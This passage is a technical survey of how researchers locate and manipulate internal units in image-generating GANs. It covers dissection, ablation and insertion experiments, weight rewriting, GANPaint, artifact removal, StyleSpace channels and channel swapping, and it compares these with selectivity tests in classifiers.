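According to MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, failed attempts to add doors to the sky led Bau to look for the equivalent of an "if" statement inside the generator. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) also describes how failed insertions led to a method for changing what the generator has learned.

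The method treats a layer's weights W as a memory. The values of all units at one location in the previous layer form a key, k, and the weights turn it into a small pattern in the next layer, v ≈ Wk. To attach a new pattern to a chosen key k*, Bau and colleagues changed the weights as follows:

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k*

C records which combinations of unit values are common across images, and Λ sets the new pattern. The change at any location is Λ multiplied by dᵀk, so it is large where the key k aligns with d and small elsewhere. Unlike an insertion, the change affects every image the generator makes afterward.

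They used this method to make trees grow out of church towers in StyleGAN2, a later type of GAN. Over 10,000 images, the edit turned 49% of dome pixels into trees, while a similar edit turned 92% into spires. The gap could mean that an unusual combination is harder to produce. It could also arise because the spire edit was allowed to change the weights in ten directions and the tree edit in only one, or because the segmentation model is less likely to recognise a tree on a tower.

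A second experiment examined how inserting an object affects distant parts of the image. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, switching on window units adds windows to a wall and reflections to shiny tabletops. Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens with and without windows and marked the lit areas far from the windows. They then adjusted the weights of one layer to make those areas dark with a window and bright without one. Changing the weights of layer 6 in a single direction was enough. After this change, adding windows made the reflections weaker.

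The reflections make the picture more realistic, but they are evidence against strict control, because the edit also changes the rest of the image. The reversal also shows that a window unit's effect depends on more than the unit itself, since the same units had opposite effects on the tabletops after the weights of another layer changed. These edits did not test whether doors could be added to the sky, and MIT News reported that every attempt to change some rules failed.

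### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues built a painting program, GANPaint, on these interventions. The user picks a concept such as "door" or "brick" and brushes over the part of the image where it should be added or removed. The later layers then compute the pixels.

This makes editing quick but imprecise. In one example, a user paints a dome on a church and the dome replaces the steeple. Antonio Torralba, who oversaw the project, said in MIT News' *Teaching artificial intelligence to create visuals with more common sense* that the program may draw nothing when the user picks an impossible location. He presented this as a sign of what GANs learn about scenes, but it also limits the control of a user who wants, for example, a floating door.

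### From generated images to photographs

The first version of GANPaint worked only on images that the generator had made, because only these come with unit values to change. Editing a photograph requires finding unit values from which the generator would reproduce it. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues looked for these values in layer4 in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020, first presented in 2019). A separate network estimated the values, and an optimisation step refined them by comparing the resulting image with the photograph.

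For images from the generator itself, the recovered values correlated with the true ones at about 99.9%. Reconstructions of real photographs were much less accurate. The church generator reproduced the rough layout and colours but left out people and vehicles, and the bedroom generator left out some decorations. If a user added a door to such a reconstruction of a church, the result would also differ from the original photograph in other ways.

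Bau and colleagues therefore adapted the generator to each photograph. They kept the early layers fixed, so that the door units would keep their effect, and let only the later layers change. Each of these layers has its values multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is a grid of small corrections. The program chooses the corrections to minimise

difference from the photograph outside the edited area + 0.1 × size of the corrections

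The comparison excludes the edited area, because otherwise the optimisation would remove the new door. The second term keeps the corrections small. Adjusting the later layers' weights directly worked less well, because it fitted the photograph too closely and produced artefacts after an edit. The full procedure took 1,000 steps and just under 30 seconds on one graphics processor, and the program showed a faster, rougher preview while it ran.

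The edit resembles the earlier insertion. At the chosen locations, the program replaces the relevant units' values with their averages for the object, multiplied by a strength s that the user can set. An s of 0 removes the object, and higher values add one. The averages can also come from a reference photograph, which lets the user copy the look of another building's dome.

In a test of edited photographs, 206 online workers compared the adapted generator with each alternative method 1,200 times. They preferred the generator without adaptation in 37.4% of comparisons, so the adaptation clearly helped. They preferred Laplacian blending, an older way of merging one picture into another, in 47.2%. With only 20 edited images in the test, this is too close to 50% to show that the adapted generator is reliably better than blending. The ratings also measure only how realistic an insertion looks,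 so they don't show how often insertion succeeds.

In *Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation*, Pan, Zhan and colleagues (2020) also adapt the generator to the photograph instead of keeping it fixed. Adaptation can restore details of an existing picture, but it does not let the units add more kinds of objects. Bau and colleagues could not add cars or signs to a church scene because the church generator had not learned to generate them.

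### Why removal can succeed where addition fails

Switching on the door units is enough to add a door on many walls, but not in the sky. Ablation would not reveal this limit, because it tests a unit only where the object already exists. At an existing door, the wall, the neighbouring values and everything else the door needs are already in place, so taking away one necessary part removes the door. Insertion supplies only one part and depends on the location for the rest.

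Suppose doors occupy 1% of locations, bare walls 39%, and sky, trees and grass 60%, and the later layers draw a door wherever both door units and wall units are on. Ablating the door units removes every door, but switching them on everywhere adds doors at all the wall locations and fails at the 60% covered by sky, trees and grass. The average causal effect (ACE) does not show this difference. Doors would cover 40% of locations after insertion and none after ablation, so the normalised ACE would be 0.40/0.01, or 40, which is very high even though insertion fails at most locations.

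Addition can also succeed where removal fails, as it did with the interchangeable units of the toy generator.

The main 2020 results measure removal with trees and addition with doors, so the two cannot be compared directly. To compare them for one object, researchers could switch off the 20 door units at existing doors and switch on the same units on bare walls, on windows and in the sky.

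## Removing visual defects by switching units off

Generators also produce visual defects, such as stains on walls, see-through churches and hair that blends into the background. Several groups have tried to remove these defects by ablating units. This is a useful second test because measuring the result does not depend on the segmentation model. People can judge whether an image looks better, and the FID uses a different network, trained to classify photographs.

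### Twenty units picked by eye

In 2018, Bau and colleagues looked for units that caused visual defects among the 512 units in layer4 of a Progressive GAN. For each unit, they displayed the ten images out of 1,000 in which it was most active, and flagged the unit if those images had obvious flaws. Finding 20 such units took about ten minutes. They then switched off all 20 and, for comparison, 20 randomly chosen units.

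| Units ablated | FID | Changed image preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | |
| 20 picked by eye | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The preferences come from 20,000 judgements by online workers. Switching off randomly chosen units had no effect on either measure, so the improvement depends on which units are chosen.

The improvement in FID would probably be smaller in a random sample of generated images. Bau and colleagues compared 50,000 photographs with 10,000 generated images that strongly activate the 20 units, the ones that ablation changes most. Some of the improvement may also come from the images becoming more varied. FID rises when a set of images is less varied than the photographs, and images that activate the same few units are likely to resemble each other.

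*On the Units of GANs*, the 2019 abstract by Bau and colleagues, gives different figures for what appears to be the same test. The FID is 52.87 before ablation and 32.11 after it, and the preference is 79.0%. The abstract does not explain the difference. The FID falls by slightly less than 40% in both versions.

Bau and colleagues also selected units automatically, using the kind of FID score that had filtered out spurious labels. They computed each unit's score from the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 had also been picked by eye, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Ablating these 20 units brought the FID to 27.6, and ablating all 30 units from both sets brought it to 26.1. The manual and automatic sets did almost equally well, though they share only half their units. The ten shared units may account for most of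 the improvement, and ablating them alone would test this.

Neither selection method compares where a unit is active with where the defect appears. The experiment therefore shows that switching units off can repair images, but it does not test whether those units match the defects.

### Matching units to defective regions

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) used matching. To mark defects, they first labelled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or defective, because the discriminator's scores for normal and defective faces overlapped too much to separate them. They then trained a classifier to distinguish normal images, defective images and real photographs. A technique called Grad-CAM highlighted the regions that contributed most to the classifier's "defective" score, and these regions served as the masks for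 matching.

Tousi and colleagues then computed the IoU between these masks and the top 0.5% of each unit's activity, as in dissection. A unit's "defective score" is its average IoU over the defective images.

Unlike the usual IoU, this score is calculated for each image and then averaged, so an image with a small stain counts as much as one with a ruined building. It also leaves out normal images, so it does not directly penalise a unit that is active in the same places in those images. Such a unit may get a high score even if it is also necessary for generating normal images.

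### Churches, bedrooms and faces

Tousi and colleagues tested three Progressive GANs. About 17% of the church images, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms were defective by their criteria. For each generator they corrected 1,000 defective images in several ways and calculated the FID against 1,000 photographs.

| Images | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, unchanged | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
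| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units with the highest IoU ablated | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| Gradual correction over several layers | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |
| Normal, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

These values are not comparable with those from 2018, because the FID depends on how many images go into it.

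Switching off the units with the highest IoU closed 57% of the gap between defective and normal images for churches and 51% for bedrooms, but only 12% for faces. The results differed this much even though the generators were of the same type and the units were matched in the same way. A ranking by IoU is therefore useful for choosing which units to switch off first, but it doesn't predict how much this will reduce the defects.

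For faces, ablating random units raised the FID by 5.9 points, while ablating the matched units lowered it by 0.8. The match still identified units that were much safer to remove, though this does not prove that those units caused the defects.

Switching off the units selected by the older FID method made faces worse than switching off random units did. One weakness of that method is that a set of images can differ from the photographs because it is unusual rather than defective. In the church generator, Tousi and colleagues found a unit that had the fifth-worst FID out of 512, yet the images that activated it most looked natural.

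Random ablation did harm in all three generators that Tousi and colleagues tested, but did none in the 2018 study. The number of units switched off may explain the difference. Tousi and colleagues say they used 20% of the units in all experiments. If that includes the random ablations, they switched off about 102 units in a layer of 512, compared with 20 in the 2018 study.

### The cost of ablating more units

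Results also varied between defects. When Tousi and colleagues ablated the 20 units with the highest defective scores in one layer, a shadow disappeared from one image, but a hole in a church wall and a texture fault stayed in others. Several units contributed to the texture fault, and the top 20 did not include all of them. Ablating 15 units picked by eye for this fault removed it. Because the score averages over every kind of defect, units linked to an uncommon defect may rank low.

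Switching off more units would include some that the ranking missed, but it also damages the image. In one church image, a stain in the corner shrank as more units were switched off, but the trees and the building deteriorated. The FID rose steeply with the number of units switched off. Tousi and colleagues also found units whose most activating images had no clear concept in common. Switching off such a unit may remove parts of ordinary objects along with part of a defect.

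A generator can depend on a defect. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) describes a droplet-shaped blemish in StyleGAN's feature maps that usually starts to form at a resolution of 64×64 and grows stronger in later layers. In a rare case where the droplet failed to develop, the image came out severely corrupted, and the paper concludes that the generator relies on the droplet completely. No units were switched off in this case, but it suggests that switching off a defect's units could ruin an image if later layers depend on them. StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2, addressed the problem with a redesigned generator.

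### A gradual correction

To limit the damage, Tousi and colleagues replaced ablation in one layer with weaker changes in several:

new value = λ × (1 − s) × old value

Here s is the unit's defective score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A unit with a score of 1 keeps none of its value, and one with a score of 0.5 keeps 45%. Setting λ to 0 would make the method the same as ordinary ablation.

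The program applies this rule to the 20% of units with the highest scores in the first layer, computes the second layer from the altered values, and repeats this up to layer 6. Continuing to layer 9 or 12 sharply raised the FID for faces. Tousi and colleagues stop at layer 6 because previous work indicated that shallow layers handle more abstract features and deeper layers handle local detail.

The gradual correction had the lowest FID of any method in all three generators. It came within 1.6 points of normal images for churches, but improved the FID by only 1.5 points for faces. The correction weakens most units instead of removing them and also acts on more layers, so we can't tell from the table which of these changes produced the gain over single-layer ablation.

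### About half of the images repaired

People then judged 500 corrected images from each generator, using written lists of defects such as missing necks, transparent churches and bedrooms without a bed.

| Generator | Judged normal after correction | Judged improved |
|---|---|---|
| Churches | 54.5% | 86.1% |
| Bedrooms | 46.8% | 95.5% |
| Faces | 53.0% | 96.0% |

The correction closed 94% of the FID gap to normal images for churches and 23% for faces, but raters accepted about half of the images in both cases. Generators with the same FID can still produce visibly different images. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* shows two cat generators that both have an FID of 8.53, although one produces cat-shaped objects more often.

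The contrast between churches and faces may therefore be smaller than it appears in the FID table. The ratings can't be used to confirm this for ordinary ablation of matched units, because people judged only the gradual correction. The ratings may also be slightly too favourable, because some borderline images that one person called defective would pass as normal on a second look even without correction. Mixing unchanged images into the test would show how many of them do.

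In several portraits with flawed backgrounds, the correction also removed the person's glasses or sunglasses. Tousi and colleagues describe this as improving an image by simplifying it, and suspect that the classifier had learned an undesirable feature. For example, if many faces in the defective group wore glasses, the classifier could have treated glasses as a sign of a defect, and the matching would then have selected units that draw glasses. Alternatively, the same units may help draw both glasses and backgrounds. Checking whether the Grad-CAM masks cover the glasses would help decide between these explanations.

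Other corrections turned a face to a different angle or altered the structure of a church. A rater who looks only for defects can accept such an image as repaired. Tousi and colleagues also tried correcting only the marked region of each image, which left the rest largely unchanged. This would preserve the glasses as long as they were outside the marked region.

### Repairs without a match

Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, chose what to switch off by how rarely it is active, without matching it to a concept. They worked with single cells of a featuremap instead of whole units. They used 30,000 random vectors to estimate how often each cell is positive. Then, in each image, they set to zero the active cells that are positive in at most 30% of images. They tested this on 1,300 defective faces from StyleGAN2.

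| Cells set to zero | Layers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.9 |
| Active in at most 30% of images | 0, 1 and 3 | 29.6 |
| Active in at most 30% of images | 0, 1, 3 and 5 | 39.2 |
| Active in at most 50% of images | 0, 1 and 3 | 38.5 |
| Random 30% of the active cells | 0, 1 and 3 | 178.0 |

The selection used no masks or defect labels, so a generator can be repaired without matching its units to concepts. As before, going one layer further or raising the limit to 50% lost about half of the gain. In layer 0 alone, random removal lowered the FID to 43.5, slightly lower than the 44.9 from removing the rare cells. A lower FID is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the source of the defects, unless random removal does clearly worse.

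Choi and colleagues also found that images with many rarely active cells were more varied as well as less realistic. Switching off too many of these cells removed the images' distinctive features and left them generic. The vanished glasses may be one such feature, because most faces in the training photographs probably don't have glasses.

Another method that uses no labels had the opposite pattern of results to matching. In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) selected 100 units whose activity was concentrated in a small range of random vectors. They measured the result with a realism score, which compares each image with similar photographs and is higher for more realistic images. In Progressive GANs, the correction raised the score for faces from 1.011 to 1.018, but lowered it for churches from 1.012 to 1.000 and for bedrooms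 from 1.017 to 1.002. It raised the score in all four StyleGAN2 generators they tested, though by only 0.001 for horses.

Matching had helped images of churches and bedrooms most and faces least, at least by FID. The amount of control thus depends on both the generator and how researchers select the units. The two studies also used different measures and sets of defective images, which could explain part of the reversal.

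### Watermarks on churches

Some of the churches that StyleGAN2 generates have text across the middle or along the bottom, like the watermarks on stock photographs in the training set. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues marked this text in ten generated images and found the 60 units that correlated with it most strongly. They then counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 images after different changes to the generator.

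| Change | Marks in the middle | Marks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| One change to the weights | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the 30 units removed all the text in the middle but not all the text at the bottom, although Bau and colleagues had used text from both places to select the units. Ablating 60 units removed only two more marks and began to distort the churches.

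Changing the weights with the method that grew trees from church towers removed every mark and altered the rest of the image very little. Bau and colleagues used a single target image, which ablating the 30 units had already cleaned. Unlike ablation, this method responds to a particular combination of unit values, which may be why it could separate the text from the church.

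## Other ways to find the parts of a generator that control an image

Bau and colleagues matched units to concepts before changing any units, so the matching could select units that have no effect on the image. Between 2018 and 2020, at least four other groups searched by altering something inside the generator, recording how the image changed, and using that result to decide what the altered part does.

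### Changing one channel slightly

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied StyleGAN2, which first turns the random vector z into a second vector, w. Each layer then uses w to compute one number for every unit that enters its convolution, and scales the unit's whole featuremap by that number. Wu and colleagues call these numbers style channels. A generator of 1024×1024 faces has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 scale featuremaps and 3,040 affect only how the generator converts featuremaps into colours.

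Raising a style channel strengthens a unit wherever the unit is active, so this cannot place a door at a chosen spot as insertion can.

To find out where a channel acts, Wu and colleagues computed a gradient map. For each place in the image, the map gives the amount by which the pixels would change if the channel changed very slightly and all the others stayed the same. They computed the map on a 32×32 grid and compared it with the regions that a segmentation model marked in the image:

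overlap(u, c) = cells in both masks ÷ (cells in the region's mask)²

Here u is the channel and c is the region, such as hair. The gradient mask contains the cells with the largest gradients, with the threshold chosen to make the mask as large as the region. The square in the denominator favours small regions. For example, suppose hair covers 200 cells and the gradient mask shares 150 of them. The overlap is 150/40,000, or about 0.004. If the eyes cover 10 cells and the mask for the eyes shares 5, the overlap is 5/100, or 0.05. The channel counts as an eye channel in this image, although its mask fits the hair better.

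Wu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 images. They called a channel local if the same region came first in most of the images and no other region came first more than half as often.

| Generator | Featuremap channels | Local channels | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% | clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% | windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% | bed |

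None of the 3,040 colour channels was local. The high share for faces may be partly due to the portraits all showing the face in about the same position, so a channel that always alters the top of the picture will almost always overlap hair. In bedrooms, where the position of the furniture varies, the same channel would overlap different objects in different images. The face generator also had its own segmentation model with a different list of regions.

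Unlike IoU, the gradient map can reveal that the later layers don't use a unit, because the unit's gradient is then zero however closely its activity follows the trees. An earlier method by Collins and colleagues lacks this advantage. *StyleFusion* (Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as squaring a channel's activations and adding them up inside each region. A channel scores 1 for a region if all its activity falls there, which *StyleFusion* describes as the channel's influence lying entirely within the region. But the calculation uses only activity, so a unit that is active only where there are trees would also score 1 for trees even if the later layers didn't use it.

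The gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, and a large change can have a different effect. If either of two units is enough on its own to draw a tree, slightly weakening one may change nothing, and both gradients will be close to zero. The threshold also discards the strength of the effect. The gradient mask is always the same size as the region, so a channel that barely alters the image gets as large a mask as one that changes it a lot.

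### Where a channel acts and what it does

Wu and colleagues then changed the most local channels of the face generator and judged for themselves whether each produced a meaningful change.

| Region | Meaningful among the top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Eyebrows | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Hair | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Mouth | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Nose | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Clothes | 5 | 6 | 9 |
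| Eyes | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ears | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Neck | 2 | 4 | 7 |

In each region, between 4 and 10 of the ten most local channels changed something recognisable. Across all nine regions, 82% of the top five channels did so, 69% of the top ten and 57% of the top twenty. A channel with a higher overlap is therefore more likely to change something recognisable, but the overlap doesn't indicate what it changes. The four ear channels that Wu and colleagues display all have the same region, but they control different things: the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

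Many of these channels also change how something looks without adding or removing it. A channel that changes the shape of an ear controls the picture in a weaker sense than a set of units that can remove a tree.

To find channels for a particular attribute, Wu and colleagues used example images. They compared each channel's value in portraits with grey hair, for instance, with its normal range, and ranked the channels by

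θ = |average deviation from the normal mean| ÷ spread of the deviations among the examples

Deviations are in units of the channel's normal standard deviation. If a channel averages 3 standard deviations above its mean in the grey-haired portraits, with a spread of 0.5, its θ is 3 / 0.5 = 6.

This ranking involves no intervention. Like IoU, it measures association, but across images instead of across places in an image. Wu and colleagues tested it by changing the top 30 channels for each of 26 attributes and looking at the results. For 16 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute without visibly changing others. The top-ranked channel did so for 14 of these, or 54% of all 26 attributes.

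Most of the ten attributes that failed occur together with others in the training photographs. High cheekbones go with smiling, and youth goes with the absence of wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, each of which has its own channel. The search for local channels found a suitable channel for arched eyebrows and another for bushy eyebrows, both of which the ranking had missed.

Wu and colleagues tested sideburns, smiling and grey hair, and found that combining the two kinds of evidence worked better than using examples alone. With only 20 example portraits and the search limited to channels active in the relevant part of the face, a verified channel was among the top five more than 92% of the time.

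They also measured side effects, which the average causal effect leaves out. To compute their measure, Attribute Dependency, they change images that lack an attribute until a classifier's score for it has moved by a set amount, then record how far the scores for all other attributes have moved. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing a single style channel disturbed the other attributes less than did two earlier methods that change many channels.

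The measure depends on classifiers trained on photographs in which attributes occur together. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could detect lipstick on a woman but miss it on a man. They therefore used the change in the classifier's score instead of its classification, but attributes other than lipstick may still affect the score.

### Swapping channels between two images

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018), Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues generated two images from random vectors z₁ and z₂. At one layer, they kept most of the first image's featuremaps but replaced those of a chosen group of channels with the second image's. The later layers turned this mixture into a hybrid image.

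The effect of a group E is its influence map:

IM(E) = average of |hybrid image − first image| over many pairs z₁, z₂

The subtraction is pixel by pixel, so the map is brightest where the swap changes the image most. Besserve and colleagues took absolute values because a group can brighten a place in one image and darken it in another, and these changes would otherwise cancel.

The toy generator in which units A and B copy the same random number t shows how this differs from matching. If t is 1 in half of the images, swapping A alone gives the following average change in the tree:

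| Rule in the later layers | IoU of A with trees | Influence of A |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a tree if B is on | 1 | 0 |
| Draw a tree if A or B is on | 1 | 0.25 |
| Draw a tree if A and B are both on | 1 | 0.25 |
| Draw a tree if A is on | 1 | 0.50 |

The influence is zero only for the idle unit. It doesn't distinguish the second rule, where A is sufficient for a tree, from the third, where A is necessary, because the absolute value is the same whether a tree appears or vanishes. Keeping the sign and counting gains and losses separately would distinguish the two rules.

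Swapping also needs no segmentation model, which removes one source of error. But an influence map shows only where the pixels changed, so a person still has to look at the hybrids to see whether the nose became longer or just lighter.

### Faithful interventions

Setting a unit to zero may give it a value that it never takes in normal use. A swapped group always has values that occurred together in a real run of the generator, but their combination with the other channels may still be new. In the toy generator, swapping A alone can produce A = 1 with B = 0, which never happens otherwise. Swapping both units together cannot produce that combination.

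Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if the unaltered generator could also have made every image it produces. They call a group of channels modular if any values the group can take can occur together with any values the other channels can take. Swapping a modular group's values for others it can take is always faithful, because the later layers still receive a combination that the unaltered generator could produce.

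A group of channels is provably safe to swap if it and the remaining channels depend on separate parts of the random vector. Ordinary generators do not meet this condition, since each channel usually depends on the whole vector. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for a trained network, and whether a swap is safe has to be tested by experiment.

As indirect evidence, Besserve and colleagues computed the FID of hybrid faces from BEGAN, another type of GAN. By this measure, three kinds of hybrid made by swapping were 2%, 14% and 16% farther from real faces than ordinary generated faces were. A small increase in the average does not rule out a few impossible faces.

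Users may also want an intervention that is not faithful. When Besserve and colleagues mixed a koala with a teddy bear in BigGAN, a generator trained on many kinds of object, one hybrid showed a teddy bear in a tree. If BigGAN would never have made this picture on its own, the intervention was unfaithful and gave more control than normal use does.

### From single channels to modules

A layer has too many possible groups of channels to test them all, so Besserve and colleagues grouped the channels using each one's influence map. They smoothed each map and kept the brightest quarter of its pixels. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method for splitting data into additive parts, to find a few template patterns that together approximate all the maps. They assigned each channel to the group whose template contributed most to its map.

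They chose three groups after clustering overlapping portions of the channels twice and checking how often a channel landed in the same group both times. With three groups this happened more than 90% of the time, and with four it happened much less often.

These results came from a variational autoencoder, a generator that learns by compressing images into short codes and rebuilding them. Its three groups corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. In a GAN trained on the same portraits, three groups were again the most stable, but they matched familiar concepts less well. One covered the eyes, the mouth and the top of the head, another the rest of the face, and the third the sides of the image, including hair and background.

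The GAN's hybrids still looked good, so a group of channels can be easy to exchange even if it matches no named concept. A search limited to named concepts could miss such a group.

The clustering suits portraits better than scenes. An influence map is an average over many images, and in portraits the eyes are always in roughly the same place. In bedrooms, the map for a channel that draws windows would be blurred across the whole wall, much like the map for a channel that draws paintings. Keeping the brightest quarter of every map also discards the strength of the effect, as the threshold for style channels does.

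In BEGAN, swapping channels in one layer did not change the image noticeably. Besserve and colleagues had to swap the same group in layers 5 and 6, and changing two successive layers was also more effective in BigGAN. They thought the most likely reason was the greater number of layers. The unswapped channels in layer 5 may still describe the first face, and layer 6 may use them to restore some of what the swap removed. Swapping the group again in layer 6 would then remove what was restored.

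Both generators also have connections that skip layers, and BigGAN feeds the random vector directly into later blocks, so information about the first image can bypass the altered layer. Comparing two generators of equal depth, one with such connections and one without, would help separate the two explanations. In either case, a weak effect in one layer does not show that a group is unimportant.

### Moving the random vector and scoring again

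In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) looked for directions in the space of random vectors instead of units. They generated 500,000 images and used existing classifiers to score each one for attributes such as "indoor lighting". For each attribute, they took the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images and fitted a flat boundary between the two sets of vectors that produced them.

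A boundary shows that the vectors differ on average, which is an association. To test for an effect, Yang and colleagues moved 1,000 new vectors across the boundary's direction, generated the images again and measured the change in score:

Δs = average of max( F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0 )

F is the classifier's score for the attribute, n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and λ is the step size, which they set to 2. A large Δs means that moving along n strengthens the attribute. For StyleGAN, they applied the same test to each layer's own version of the vector.

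Their check on a bedroom generator shows that a boundary can be associated with an attribute without controlling it. The least accurate boundary, for "railroad", still separated its two sets with 72.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Bedrooms do not contain railways, but the classifier still gives some bedrooms higher "railroad" scores than others, and the boundary can reflect whatever those bedrooms have in common. The accuracies were too similar across attributes to identify which ones a user can change.

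Frequency was no better a guide, because the most common attributes were "no horizon", "man-made" and "enclosed area", which are true of almost every bedroom. Scoring again after the move filtered these out and gave higher scores to "wood" and "indoor lighting". It also identified "cluttered space", which is less common but can be changed.

The formula has two weaknesses. A low Δs for "enclosed area" could mean that the generator has no control over it, or that the score was already near its maximum in every image and had no room to rise. Moving in the opposite direction would distinguish these cases. The formula also counts every fall in the score as zero. If a move raises the score by 0.1 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.1 in the others, the average change is 0 but Δs is 0.05. Moves in random directions would show how much of each Δs comes from this effect.

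The same classifier is used both to choose the direction and to evaluate the result, just as the segmentation model is used for both steps in the search for causal units. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate classifiers lead to poor boundaries.

Moving the vector changes many units at once, so it shows that the generator can vary an attribute but not which units are responsible. Tests on single layers narrow down where those units are. In a StyleGAN with 14 layers, the first two mainly affected the layout of a room, the next four its objects, the next six attributes such as lighting, and the last two its colours. Moving the vector towards "indoor lighting" in every layer also changed the furniture, but moving it only in the attribute layers did not. Restricting a change to the right layers can therefore reduce side effects even when nobody knows what the individual units do.

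In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2020) used a similar test on each of the 100 numbers in a GAN's random vector. They shifted one number at a time in a generator of small clothing images and recorded how a classifier's score changed. Only a few numbers had a large effect on any one type of clothing. When they searched for the important numbers by optimisation instead, the two selections agreed by 75% on average, but by only 40% for one of the ten types, so the numbers selected depend partly on the search method.

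### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The survey by De Mitri and colleagues still presents dissection as matching followed by intervention. It describes the matched units as "responsible for generating the object" before intervention has tested them. All these methods were designed to avoid inferring from a match alone that a unit controls the image.

Several recent studies of GANs use StyleGAN2 and its style channels. In *Generative Fields*, He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025) used only the sizes of the convolutions to calculate how much of a 256×256 image one cell of a featuremap can affect.

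| Grid of the featuremap | Largest area one cell can affect |
|---|---|
| 8×8 | 251×251 pixels |
| 32×32 | 59×59 pixels |
| 128×128 | 11×11 pixels |

One cell on the 8×8 grid covers a square of only 32×32 pixels but can affect nearly the whole image. This is an upper limit, and the area it actually affects may be much smaller. IoU compares a unit's activity with objects in the same place, so it cannot detect effects further away, such as the reflections that window units add to tabletops.

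He and colleagues also trained networks to adjust the style channels so that a generated face takes on the head pose and expression of a reference photograph. They report that an edit relies on few of the generator's 4,928 channels. The training selects these channels for their effect on the image, without first matching them to a region.

In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) trained StyleGAN2 on macaque faces. They changed style channels one at a time and found several that correspond to particular movements of the mouth or eyes. Most available photographs showed neutral faces, so they first created more expressions by transferring movements from computer-generated videos to still photographs. Even then, the generator reproduced small eye movements poorly until they gave errors around the eyes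 extra weight in training. These training choices probably affect which controls a search can find, since no channel can control blinking if the generator never learned to draw a blink.

*Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) examines how a StyleGAN2 generator represents gloss in images with different artistic styles. It uses a separate copy of the vector w for each layer instead of single style channels. Each number in a copy affects all the style channels of its layer, and Wu and colleagues found that changing one number usually altered several attributes at once. Using these copies makes existing images easier to reconstruct, but the effects cannot be attributed to one unit.

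Swapping is now common under the name activation patching. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes this as replacing activations from one input with those from another at chosen places in a network, which is how Besserve and colleagues made hybrid faces. The 2025 paper calls the method particularly effective in transformers, the type of network behind language models, and develops interventions for variational autoencoders. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) notes that most of the literature studies networks that classify or predict, not generators. It adds that generators are harder to study partly because they output a whole image instead of a single prediction.

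## Whether matching predicts control in classifiers, diffusion models and language models

In 2018, when Bau and colleagues first dissected GANs, researchers already disagreed about how much classifiers depend on units that respond mainly to one category. One group had found that switching off the most selective units did little harm, and another replied that the answer depended on how one measured the harm. Researchers have since run similar tests on diffusion models and language models. Some score how well part of a network indicates a concept separately from how well it controls that concept.

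### Selective units in classifiers

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit of a classifier favours one category of image:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's mean activity for the category that activates it most, and m₂ is its mean activity over all other categories. The score ranges from 0 for a unit equally active for every category to 1 for a unit active for only one.

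They then set single units to zero and recorded how much the classifier's error on new images rose. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. They did not test units that respond to features smaller than a whole category, and left open whether the result would hold for those.

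They also found that switching units off in the CIFAR-10 networks by setting them to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. These networks use a ReLU, so zero is probably a common value in normal use. Setting units to zero may do more damage in Progressive GAN, which uses a leaky ReLU.

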